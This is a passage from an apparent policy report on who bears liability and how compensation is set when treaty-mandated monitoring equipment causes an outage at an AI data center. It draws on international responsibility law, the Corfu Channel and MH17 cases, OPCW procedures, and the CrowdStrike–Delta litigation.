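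Outside engineers differed in their confidence in the result. Álvaro De La Puente Gil of the University of León told Science Media Centre Spain (2026) that the report had a broad technical foundation and an appropriate method. Paul McArdle, who wrote the WattClarity article, questioned how complete its account of the causes could be when records were missing. These judgments are compatible, because an appropriate method cannot make up for data that nobody recorded.

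The panel recommended a permanent framework for sharing data so that future investigators would not have to negotiate access after each event. An AI treaty could go further by requiring the operator and the inspectorate to agree on the list of records, the confidentiality terms and the laboratories before any equipment is installed.

Investigating the recovery took even longer. Spain's competition regulator inspected nine hydroelectric stations and a distribution company, and finished its report on the recovery on September 30, 2026. According to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, the regulator found that some stations in the restart plans had been unavailable when needed.

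#### Who still disagreed

Competing explanations appeared long before the panel finished. On June 17, 2025, the Spanish government published a report that identified insufficient voltage control, planning failures and premature disconnections (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*). Red Eléctrica (2025) pointed to possible problems inside a power plant and to plants that disconnected when they should not have. The panel reviewed both reports as evidence.

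The dispute over who was to blame for the blackout continued after the European expert panel's final report. Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's leaders, said there was no single culprit and that finding one had not been the panel's task (El Periódico, *La investigación europea sobre el apagón no señala culpables*, 2026). OKDiario's *Los expertos europeos tampoco señalan a ningún culpable por el apagón* reported Red Eléctrica's response that the report showed no cause attributable to it, and noted that compensation worth millions was at stake.

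Three months later, the electricity companies' association, Aelec, still held the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, responsible. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that Aelec's president said Red Eléctrica had run the system that day with the year's lowest level of conventional spinning generation, despite earlier warnings about voltage control. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary for journalists, leaves liability to national authorities.

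## Deciding who is responsible

In the invented case, the leading explanation for the nine-hour outage is a loose terminal on the treaty power meter. The inspectorate's staff, a contractor or the operator's own electrician might have left it loose. To decide who is responsible, a body that both sides have accepted must apply rules on which party answers for each person's acts and on how much proof is enough.

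### Whose conduct counts

The International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote the rules most lawyers would start from. Its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* cover states, and its *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* cover bodies such as the IAEA. Under both, a state or organization is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. An inspector's honest mistake might be attributable to the inspectorate without breaching any obligation, unless the treaty includes a duty not to disrupt the site.

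| Who acted | When it counts as a state's conduct (2001) | When it counts as an organization's conduct (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own officials | When they act in that capacity (Article 4) | When they perform its functions (Article 6) |
| A private person or company | When it uses governmental authority that the law gave it (Article 5), or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8) | When the organization has charged it with carrying out, or helping to carry out, one of its functions (Articles 2 and 6) |
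| Staff on loan from a state | When they exercise the borrowing state's authority (Article 6) | When the organization has effective control over what they did (Article 7) |
| Officials who disobey orders | Still counts, if they act in an official capacity (Article 7) | Still counts, if they act in an official capacity and within the organization's overall functions (Article 8) |
| Anyone else | When the state later adopts the conduct as its own (Article 11) | When the organization later adopts the conduct as its own (Article 9) |

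Neither the 2001 articles on states nor the 2011 articles on international organizations form a treaty. Courts often cite the 2001 articles, but the 2011 articles have less practice behind them. Alain Pellet, a French international lawyer, objects that organizations "are definitely not states" and that copying the rules for states is hard to defend. For example, an inspectorate cannot raise taxes to pay damages. The OPCW Director-General had a similar worry in 1998. More specific rules override both sets, so the parties to an AI treaty could write their own.

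A *seconded inspector* is on loan from a government that still employs them. Suppose one short-circuits a supply cable while fitting a meter. If the inspectorate planned the visit and gave the orders, it had effective control and is responsible for the mistake. If the inspector's home government had secretly ordered the damage, the act would count as that government's. The host might then also claim against the inspectorate, arguing that the inspector abused an official role.

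A contractor that installs meters for an international inspectorate is helping to carry out one of the inspectorate's functions, so the contractor's mistakes would probably count as the inspectorate's own. This is less certain when the inspectorate is a foreign state. The host would have to show that the contractor was using governmental authority, or that the foreign state directed or controlled the work that went wrong. A contract to install 400 meters by June might not be enough to prove either. A treaty could remove this uncertainty by making the inspectorate responsible for everyone it sends into a site, though no source proposes this.

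A *manufacturer* that only sells the meters performs no function of the inspectorate, so a badly soldered joint is the company's own failure. The inspectorate could still be responsible for its own conduct, such as approving the meter without the tests the treaty required. The manufacturer's home state would be responsible if its intelligence service had ordered a hidden switch in the meter, but not merely because the factory is on its territory, or even because it owns the company.

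A hacker who enters the site through the inspectorate's device does not become the inspectorate's agent by doing so. If the hacker is a criminal acting alone, no state is responsible for the attack itself. If a government directed the attack, it counts as that government's act, but the host would have to prove this, and the government may not be a party to the treaty. The host's best claim would probably be that the inspectorate left a known flaw unrepaired for months, but that claim requires a treaty duty to keep the devices secure. Whether a state directed the attack also affects who bears the loss within the host country, since insurers may exclude attacks by states.

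### How much proof is enough

Whoever asserts a fact normally has to prove it. The host would have to prove that the meter caused the outage, and an inspectorate that accused the operator of staging the outage would have to prove that accusation.

Courts require different levels of certainty. Civil courts in the United States and England usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not (a probability above 50%). "Clear and convincing" evidence is a stricter standard with no agreed percentage, though 75% is a common rough figure. International courts have no fixed scale, but they expect more certainty for more serious charges. Investigators sometimes use a lower standard. An OPCW team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating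 the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Such a finding may justify diplomatic pressure, but it would be a weak basis for ordering someone to pay compensation.

The invented site's probability of causation, calculated earlier from its outage counts, is 62.5%. That meets the first test but not the second, if "clear and convincing" means 75%. With the same baseline, the site would have needed six outages in the half year instead of four to reach 75%. Because the estimate is very uncertain, a tribunal might not accept even 62.5%.

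Physical evidence can change the figure substantially. A probability of 62.5% equals odds of 5 to 3. If investigators find evidence that is twice as likely to appear when the treaty equipment is at fault as when it is not, the odds double to 10 to 3, or about 77%. If the evidence is twice as likely to appear when the equipment is not at fault, such as an earlier alarm in the cooling system, the odds halve to 5 to 6, or about 45%, and the claim fails under either test.

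Identifying who made the mistake adds uncertainty to the finding of what caused the outage. Suppose it is 62.5% likely that the treaty equipment caused the outage and, if it did, 70% likely that the inspectorate's installer, rather than the operator's electrician, made the mistake. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is about 44%. Courts often test each element of a claim separately, which would let this claim succeed. A treaty should specify in advance whether the standard of proof applies to each step or to all the steps combined.

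Requiring stricter proof for graver charges could also help a host that stages an outage as a pretext. The host could present the outage as an ordinary accident and claim under the lower standard of proof, while the inspectorate would have to meet a higher one to prove sabotage. But the inspectorate can defeat the claim without proving sabotage. If the tribunal thinks there is a 45% chance that the meter failed, a 45% chance that the operator staged the outage and a 10% chance of something else, the host has not proved its case, so the inspectorate pays nothing and nobody has formally accused the host.

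### Evidence that only one side holds

The International Court of Justice, in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), considered how a state can prove what happened in a place where another state controls the evidence. On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 people and injuring 42. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, had connived with Yugoslav ships that laid them, or had at least known about them.

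The Court found no evidence for the first argument and too little for the second. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, but the judges held that such a serious charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here."

The Court accepted the third argument on indirect evidence. It held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on inference. The inferences must still "leave no room for reasonable doubt."

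Albania kept a close watch on the channel and had lookout posts on the coast. Naval experts appointed by the Court estimated that laying the mines took two to two and a half hours, with the nearest mine 500 meters from shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, they sent a blacked-out motor ship past one of the posts. Observers heard it at 1,800 meters and could also see it. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

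The same reasoning applies to both sides at a monitored data center. The operator controls the building, the staff and most of the logs, so an inspectorate that suspects a staged outage is in Britain's position and should be able to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as work saved just before the failure. The inspectorate controls the meter's firmware and keys, so a host that suspects a hidden function should be able to do the same. The rule would probably help the inspectorate more often, since the operator holds most of the evidence. It would help the inspectorate less than it helped Britain, because an inspectorate with its own sensors in the building depends less on the other side's records.

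Close surveillance can also count against the party doing it. An operator that films every electrical cabinet would struggle to claim it did not know who opened one. An inspectorate that receives a meter's temperature every minute would likewise struggle to deny knowing that the meter was overheating.

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain won without showing who laid the mines, because it could prove that Albania knew about them and gave no warning. Similarly, a host that cannot show why a meter overheated might still prove that the inspectorate knew this model overheated and gave no warning. An inspectorate might prove that the operator knew its backup switch was broken, even if it cannot prove that anyone disabled the switch on purpose.

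### Who could decide

A treaty could give the decision to a joint commission of the governments, a standing panel of experts, an arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice. The times below for the panel and arbitration are rough estimates.

| Body | Speed | Access to secrets | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commission acting by consensus | Weeks if the governments agree; no limit if they do not | Good, but each government sees what the other submits | High, because either side can block a finding against itself |
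| Standing expert panel acting by majority | A few months | Good, if members are vetted and sign secrecy agreements in advance | Low, once the seats are filled |
| Arbitration | One to three years | Moderate; hearings can be closed, but the parties choose the arbitrators only after the dispute begins | Low, if an outsider can make missing appointments |
| International Court of Justice | Two years or more | Poor; hearings are normally public, and a state can refuse to hand over documents | Very low, because the judges vote |

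On a joint commission like the one under START I, each government would judge its own case, and a host could prolong a dispute by withholding its consent.

The International Court of Justice has the most authority, but only states can be parties to its cases. A host state could sue a foreign state that ran the monitoring, but not an international inspectorate. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so an AI treaty would need a clause letting the Court hear these claims. Secrecy could also keep evidence from the Court. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce naval orders that the judges had requested, and they drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. An operator that withheld its workload log might hope for the same treatment.

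The case also shows that the technical work need not take long. The Court appointed its three naval experts on December 17, 1948. They filed their first report on January 8 and, after two of them had visited the site, a second on February 8, less than eight weeks after their appointment. The full proceedings took almost two years, from Britain's application in May 1947 to the judgment. An expert panel set up before the outage could begin this work at once.

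Arbitration of the kind in the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement produces a binding decision, and an international inspectorate can use it. Its main weakness here is that three lawyers chosen after the outage may know little about power distribution. They would need their own experts or findings from an earlier technical inquiry.

### The OPCW's confidentiality commission

The closest existing model for a standing panel is an OPCW body that handles disputes about leaked secrets. The OPCW describes it as a group of 20 independent experts, whom the member states appoint for two-year terms. Each of the five regional groups selects four. The experts serve in a personal capacity and have backgrounds in fields such as law, the chemical industry and data security. The members for 2023 to 2025 included nationals of China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

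OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) set short deadlines. After a claim arrives, the other side has 30 days to answer. The chair must offer mediation within 21 days of that answer, and the mediator must meet the parties within 15 days after they accept a plan. If both sides accepted immediately, they would meet the mediator within 66 days of the claim's arrival. If mediation fails, a panel of five can hold a hearing on the facts, and the commission must issue its final report within 30 days after the hearing ends.

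Several of the rules would suit a dispute over a meter. Either party can ask for measures to protect evidence at an inspection site. Members and outside experts sign secrecy agreements. An expert needs a party's consent to see its confidential material, but silence for seven days counts as consent. The final report covers who was responsible and how much damage resulted, with any secrets in a restricted annex.

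The voting rules also make deadlock less likely. The full commission seeks consensus, then decides questions of substance by a two-thirds majority, so five votes could block a decision if only the minimum of 14 members were present. But when a panel of five conducts conciliation, its report stands unless two-thirds of the voting members reject it, so neither a host nor an inspectorate could block a finding with the help of a few allies.

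The commission's main limitation is that it can only recommend a remedy unless both sides agree to arbitration. A party could also slow it down by rejecting one expert after another.

The commission is not known to have handled a real dispute, so nobody knows how well these procedures would work in one. In May 2016 the OPCW (2016) said that the commission had not been called on to resolve a dispute since its creation in 1997. The OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) only updated cross-references in the commission's rules. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024) told members that they were ready to act "if called upon" and described that year's mock case, in which staff from the Permanent Court of Arbitration helped for the first time. That court is separate from the OPCW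 and serves as the commission's registry to protect its independence.

The lack of cases might mean that leaks are rare, or that states see little to gain from a claim, because the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff and bringing a case would reveal the leak. An outage is harder to hide and costs money immediately, so a similar panel for data centers would probably hear more cases. Annual mock cases would still be worth copying, since they would show whether members could interpret a breaker log before they had to judge a real case.

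### Separating the facts from the blame

Aviation separates finding out what happened from deciding who is to blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Other countries with a stake in the crash, such as those where the aircraft was registered or built, can send representatives. These countries normally have 60 days to comment on the draft report. If the investigators reject a comment, the country that made it can have it attached to the report.

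The separation has practical advantages. Witnesses may speak more openly to someone who is not building a case against them. Engineers can publish a finding about a faulty part without waiting for lawyers, which would matter if hundreds of other data centers had the same meter.

Copying Annex 13's rule on who leads an investigation would be dangerous. The country where a crash happens normally leads, unless it hands the task to another country. At a data center, that rule would put the host country in charge of investigating an outage it might have staged.

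This approach was tested in a far more serious dispute after Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was destroyed over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, killing 298 people. Ukraine handed the technical investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board reported that the warhead of a Buk missile had exploded beside the cockpit. It identified a launch area of about 320 square kilometers but did not say who had fired the missile. Prosecutors from several countries investigated that question separately.

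In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands brought a case over Russia's responsibility for the crash of Flight MH17 to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). On May 12, 2025, the Council voted that their claims were "well founded in fact and in law" and that Russia had breached the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight (ICAO (2025)). Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case* noted that this was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between member states. The technical report had taken 15 months. The ruling on state responsibility came almost 11 years after the crash, though the claimants had waited more than seven years to bring the case.

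Russia rejected the ruling and appealed to the International Court of Justice on September 18, 2025. Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) reports Moscow's claims that the ruling had "opportunistic political motives" and relied on evidence fabricated by Ukraine and on an investigation led by "an interested party," the Netherlands.

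This supports a serious objection to any elaborate procedure, which is that careful fact-finding only delays the quarrel if states reject findings against them anyway. Albania similarly refused to pay the compensation that the Court set in the Corfu Channel case, and the two governments did not settle until the 1990s. A host that staged an outage to get rid of the meters would be unlikely to back down because five engineers had voted against it.

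A finding can be useful even if the losing party does not accept it. A good procedure will not make a determined government admit fault, but the other treaty parties still have to decide whether to keep the same meter in their own data centers and whether to believe the host, and they need something better than conflicting public statements from the two sides. A finding can also trigger consequences already fixed in the treaty, such as the release of a payment or the return of the equipment, without the losing party's further consent.

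Technical findings can also narrow a dispute. Russian officials at first pointed to a Ukrainian fighter jet near MH17. By 2015 the Buk's Russian manufacturer accepted that a Buk missile had destroyed the airliner, and instead disputed the missile's model and launch site. Similarly, if a host and an inspectorate agreed that a loose terminal had caused the outage, they could limit their dispute to who had loosened it.

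Russia's complaint about the Netherlands also points to a flaw that a treaty could avoid. The Dutch Safety Board led the technical inquiry, and the Dutch government later brought the claim. The Board was independent of the government, but the overlap gave Russia an easy objection. In a data center dispute, neither the host nor the inspectorate should lead the technical inquiry, and nobody who worked on it should later decide who pays.

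One workable arrangement, which no source proposes, would have a standing expert panel decide the physical cause by majority and an arbitral tribunal decide who was responsible. The tribunal would accept the panel's finding on the cause unless it contained a clear error, to avoid hearing all the evidence twice. Each side could name one of the panel's five members. The other three would be neutral and would decide any close case, but they would be as hard to find as a neutral laboratory.

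## Setting and paying compensation

If a tribunal finds that the inspectorate's installer left the terminal loose in the hypothetical data center, it still has to decide how much compensation is due. Existing monitoring agreements mostly don't specify how careless the inspectorate must have been or which losses count. Parties to an AI treaty could settle both points in advance, along with a cap, a deadline and who pays the operator while the governments are in dispute. No source proposes such terms for data centers, so the examples come from other treaties, national laws and commercial disputes over computer failures.

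### Choosing a fault standard

An operator would gain most from strict liability, under which the inspectorate pays for any outage that its equipment causes. The main argument for this standard is that the operator could not refuse the equipment, while the inspectorate chose the design, the supplier and the timing of each software update. Strict liability also means the operator does not have to prove that the inspectorate was careless, which would require test records and firmware that the inspectorate wants to keep secret.

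States have accepted strict liability for another kind of equipment that can cause damage abroad. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

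The comparison with satellites is limited because an operator controls the room where the meter is installed, while people on the ground have no control over a satellite. The convention relieves the launching state of strict liability to the extent that the claimant caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. An AI treaty would need a similar exception for staged outages, and the inspectorate would probably have to prove that the exception applied.

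Under a negligence standard, which is roughly what the IAEA has assumed applies to it, the operator would bear the loss from a hidden defect that no sensible test would have found. A treaty could make negligence easier to judge by listing the required precautions, such as a signed torque reading for each terminal and a trial of each software update at one site before the rest. Skipping a listed step would then count as negligence, with no need to argue about what was reasonable.

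An inspectorate with a small budget would prefer to pay only for gross negligence or intent, the limit that the OPCW's Director-General recommended in 1998. Under that limit, the operator recovers nothing unless it accuses the inspectorate of something close to recklessness. It would have to argue that a loose electrical terminal showed contempt for the host's safety, and that accusation is a bad way to begin a dispute between rival governments.

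A state that both hosts monitoring equipment and inspects other states would have to weigh the compensation it might receive against the compensation it might owe. If the United States and China monitored each other, the country with more monitored data centers would expect to make more claims and would therefore lean toward strict liability.

One possible compromise is strict liability up to a modest sum and negligence above it. If the threshold were $100,000 per outage, an operator could collect up to that amount once investigators found that the equipment caused the outage. To collect more, the operator would have to prove negligence.

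### Which losses count

Repair costs are the easiest to check, because the operator can produce invoices and the broken parts. They may be small if a terminal is scorched, or very large if a faulty enclosure destroys accelerators.

Lost computing needs an agreed price. At an illustrative $2.50 per accelerator-hour, the 200,000 accelerator-hours lost in the invented case are worth $500,000.

The price of $2.50 an hour is an assumption. As a rough check, Scher and colleagues put the cost of an H100 accelerator at about $31,000. Earning that back at $2.50 an hour would take about 12,500 hours, or 17 months, of continuous rental, before paying for electricity and staff. Rental prices change, and newer chips usually cost more to rent, so a treaty could refer to a published price index instead of a fixed sum. Each extra dollar per hour would add $200,000 to this claim.

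The tribunal should also deduct what the operator saved. If each accelerator and its share of the cooling use one kilowatt, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, nine idle hours save $14,400 across the 20,000 accelerators. An operator that moved urgent jobs to another site would also have a smaller loss.

Claims for delay could be much larger than these sums. Suppose the outage interrupted the training of a model that the operator expected to earn $10 billion a year. Delaying its release by one day would postpone or eliminate about $27 million in revenue, roughly 55 times the value of the lost computing. The operator could claim much more if a rival released a similar model first and won the operator's customers.

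A treaty could reasonably exclude compensation for delay. Nobody could check a claim without seeing the operator's release schedule and sales forecasts, and much of the revenue might arrive a day late rather than be lost. A treaty meant to limit AI development would also be compensating a company for developing AI more slowly. But excluding delay leaves the operator to bear what may be its largest real loss, and gives the inspectorate less reason to schedule risky maintenance between training runs. A fixed payment per lost accelerator-hour, set slightly above the rental price, would recognize some of the harm without requiring anyone to forecast sales.

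#### Claims by the operator's customers

An operator that rents out computing may owe its customers refunds or penalties after an outage. The inspectorate could reimburse these under a strict liability rule, but the operator would then have little reason to bargain over penalties in its contracts. To limit this problem, a treaty could cover only penalties in contracts that the inspectorate had seen before the outage, up to a fixed share of the customer's bill.

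The treaty would also have to specify whether compensation covers an operator's voluntary payments to customers. After a computer failure in 2016, Southwest Airlines gave passengers vouchers and other benefits, and one of its insurers argued that these were business decisions its policy did not cover. The policy covered costs that Southwest would not have incurred "but for" the interruption. In January 2026 a federal court in Texas read those words broadly, in Southwest's favor, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win in Southwest Airlines Coverage*. Similar wording in a treaty might oblige the inspectorate to reimburse payments that an operator chose to make.

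Customers might also try to sue whoever supplied the faulty equipment. Airline passengers sued the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike after one of its software updates disrupted air travel in July 2024. A court dismissed their claims, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that one passenger has since asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. Passengers who sued their airline, Delta, have had more success. A federal judge let them pursue some claims in January 2026 (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). The case against CrowdStrike involves a law specific to airlines, so it is a weak guide to data centers. A treaty could avoid this uncertainty by requiring customers to claim from the operator, which would then include those costs in a single claim.

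### Caps and the conduct that might lift them

The United Nations capped compensation for claims against its peacekeepers in June 1998, five months before the OPCW's Director-General asked for a limit on liability. General Assembly resolution 52/247 covers claims by outsiders, such as a villager injured by a UN truck. It limits compensation for injury, illness or death to $50,000 per person, unless the General Assembly approves more in an exceptional case. The UN pays for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not for pain and suffering. For damaged belongings, it pays the reasonable cost of repair or replacement. It accepts no liability for damage caused by "operational necessity".

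A $50,000 cap would cover a tenth of the lost computing in the invented case, so an AI treaty would need a different figure, perhaps one linked to the size of the site. A limit of 48 hours of computing at $2.50 would allow the invented operator up to $2.4 million per outage, with a separate limit for destroyed hardware. But if a design flaw stopped 100 such sites for two days, the claims would total $240 million, so the inspectorate would also need an annual cap. If total claims exceeded that cap, the inspectorate would reduce each claimant's payment in proportion.

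A data center operator might object to a low cap on compensation more strongly than a commercial customer would, because the operator's government would have negotiated the cap, perhaps without consulting the operator. *Damages Capped At $1M Over Power Loss Hit To Gift Cards* (Danney, 2023) reports a commercial case in which the customer had agreed to the cap in its contract. In 2023 the Georgia Court of Appeals held that customer, a financial services company, to the $1 million limit after a data services provider's two-hour power outage stopped gift card sales.

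#### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike is testing whether a contractual cap holds when a customer alleges gross negligence. The facts are close to those of a treaty device with a software fault, because CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers as a sensor that watches for attacks. On July 19, 2024, a defective update crashed 8.5 million computers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimates the cost at more than $500 million.

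Delta and CrowdStrike's June 2022 contract limits each company's liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any remaining liability "in the single-digit-millions of dollars". If he is right, the cap could save CrowdStrike more than $490 million.

Delta argues that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent because it released the update to all its customers without basic testing. Delta alleges that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to a passage of the ruling quoted by Gizmodo. It also alleges computer trespass, saying it had opted out of automatic updates.

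In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed both claims to proceed, but Delta has not yet proved either. She was applying the "indulgent standards" that courts use at an early stage, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. Delta's general arguments for damages beyond those the contract allows did not persuade her, according to CRN.

CrowdStrike (2026) wrote in its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, that the two sides were still gathering evidence. By June each company had sued the other, and no judgment or settlement had emerged by December. A cap meant to make the cost predictable has not done so more than two years after the outage.

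An AI treaty should specify whether gross negligence removes the cap on liability. If it does, every operator with a large loss will allege it. But if the cap still applies, an inspectorate that sends an untested update to every site will owe no more than one that makes an ordinary mistake. A higher cap for gross negligence would allow larger awards while still limiting them, and the treaty could reserve unlimited liability for deliberate damage.

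The Delta case also raises the question of losses that a claimant could have avoided. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of help. United Airlines canceled only about 1,500 flights after the same update. This gap shows how much the loss can depend on the victim's response, but it does not measure Delta's share of the blame, because the two airlines run different systems.

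In the invented case, the operator's backup switch failed. If it had worked and the outage had lasted only 15 minutes, each accelerator would have lost 1.25 hours, including the hour of unsaved work, and the total loss would have been $62,500. The switch's failure added the other $437,500. A tribunal could leave that part with the operator, or divide it because the failure would not have mattered if the terminal had been tight.

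### Deadlines

Under resolution 52/247, a claimant must file within six months of the damage or of discovering it, and no later than a year after the peacekeeping operation's mandate ends. The UN Secretary-General can accept late claims in exceptional circumstances. The Space Liability Convention allows a year, normally from the date of the damage or from when the claimant identifies the launching state.

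Six months would be enough for most data center claims, since the operator would already have reported the outage within a day and helped to secure the evidence. The extension for late discovery is still needed because some faults are hard to see. An optical splitter might weaken a network link for a year before anyone connected it with the errors, or pooled records might show that a batch of meters was defective long after the first one failed. For a defective batch, the six months could run from the day the inspectorate told operators about the defect.

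A final deadline for claims would still be necessary to keep out old ones revived for political reasons. It could fall two years after the inspectorate removes the device, provided that both sides keep the records until then.

### Who pays the operator

The party that pays the operator first does not have to be the one that finally bears the loss. This matters because an operator may need the money within weeks, while a dispute between governments can last for years.

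#### Claiming from the inspectorate or the manufacturer

If the operator could claim directly against the inspectorate, it would not have to depend on its government. Because the inspectorate is immune in national courts, the treaty would have to let companies use its claims panel or tribunal. The treaty could also limit the inspectorate's immunity for property damage, but courts in different countries might then rule differently on the same meter.

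The operator could usually avoid the immunity problem by suing the manufacturer, but the manufacturer's contract would be with the inspectorate, so the operator could sue for breach only if the contract gave it that right. A negligence claim might also fail, because courts in many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Gizmodo reports that CrowdStrike is relying on Georgia's version of this rule against Delta. The time an accelerator sits idle may count as a purely financial loss, unlike physical damage such as a burnt accelerator.

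#### A fund that pays without finding fault

A shared fund could pay operators without deciding whether anyone was careless. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in the United States works this way for certain vaccines. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause.

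A data center fund could similarly presume that treaty equipment caused any outage that began on a circuit behind a treaty meter within 30 days of the meter's installation or a software update. Outside that period, the operator would have to prove that the equipment caused the outage. The presumption would need an exception for cases with evidence that the operator staged the outage.

Contributions to the fund could be small. Suppose 100 sites like the hypothetical one join, and treaty equipment causes a $500,000 outage at each site every two years. The fund would pay out $25 million a year, or $12.50 for each of the sites' 2 million accelerators. At $2.50 an hour, each accelerator's computing would be worth about $21,900 a year.

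That average doesn't reflect the main danger, which is that the sites use the same devices and so can fail together. One bad update that stopped all 100 sites would cost $50 million in a day, equal to two years of contributions. The fund would need reserves, or a promise of money from the treaty parties, before the first device went into service.

#### Insurance

Insurance can cover small claims well. CrowdStrike expects its insurers to reimburse in full the settlements it has offered certain customers, an amount it describes as immaterial. An operator could also insure against its own outages and leave the insurer to pursue whoever was responsible. *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (Gross, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed insurers to seek their policyholders' losses collectively from a software company after a ransomware attack.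 But an insurer normally acquires only the rights its customer had. If the operator cannot sue an immune inspectorate, its insurer cannot either and will probably charge a higher premium.

Insurers may also dispute whether others have already compensated an operator. United's insurer refuses to cover the airline's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, claiming that third parties have fully compensated United (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). A treaty could require the operator to disclose every payment it receives and could set the order in which the insurer, the fund and the inspectorate pay.

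Sabotage is harder to insure. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program and damaged computers around the world. The drug company Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Its property insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by governments. In 2018, the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia's military for the attack.

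The New Jersey courts ruled for Merck. In 2023 an appeals court held that the war exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a non-military company, whether or not a government was behind it, so payment did not depend on who was responsible. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

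Insurers have since changed their wording. In 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies, and to specify how the parties would decide whether a state was responsible. Under such a policy, an operator could be covered if a criminal hacked a treaty meter, but not if a foreign intelligence service did. The insurer would then gain financially if a state were blamed, and the operator would gain if a criminal were. If the governments could not insure this risk, they could agree to cover it themselves through the fund.

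#### Payment by the host state

A host state could compensate the operator first and then recover the money from the inspectorate or another government. The United States adopted part of this approach in its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The provision, section 6713 of *Title 22* of the US Code, lets companies sue the US government in federal court over acts or omissions by OPCW inspectors, and the government cannot claim sovereign immunity.

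Under the section, a company can claim compensation from the government for a "taking" of its property by the government or the OPCW. The company must give notice a year before suing in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government must use that year to seek whatever diplomatic or other redress it considers appropriate. A company can also claim for a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence, without that waiting period.

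If a company in a takings case first produces enough evidence that inspectors took or disclosed its proprietary information without authorization, the government must disprove the claim. No similar rule applies to physical damage or an outage. An operator whose servers stopped would probably have to bring a tort claim and prove every part of it, including carelessness if the tort was negligence. A hidden factory defect might not support a tort claim, because the claim has to arise from the act or omission of an official or inspector.

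A data center law could give operators the same help after an outage. Once an operator showed that the failure had begun at a treaty device, the operator's government would have to prove another cause. The government could obtain the inspectorate's test records more easily than the operator could.

Section 6713 also makes it US policy to recover everything the government pays. If an inspector acted on their own country's instructions and that country refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue that country in a federal court in Washington. The United States can also seek repayment from an international tribunal or in the courts of the inspector's country.

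If an inspector's act or omission makes the United States liable, the government must impose sanctions on that inspector for at least ten years, including blocking their property and cutting off loans from US banks. The government may suspend the sanctions if the inspector repays the full amount. The section makes no exception for honest mistakes, so an inspector who left a terminal loose could face the same sanctions as a saboteur. Copying this rule into an AI treaty would discourage engineers from becoming inspectors and give those who made mistakes a strong reason to hide them from investigators.

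Australia chose a much narrower rule. Section 70 of the *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as originally enacted, provides compensation if someone damages equipment by operating it under specified inspection powers. The owner must show that this person used insufficient care or was chosen with insufficient care. The amount depends partly on whether the site's staff, if available, gave suitable warnings or guidance. This resembles a negligence standard that reduces compensation for an unhelpful site operator.

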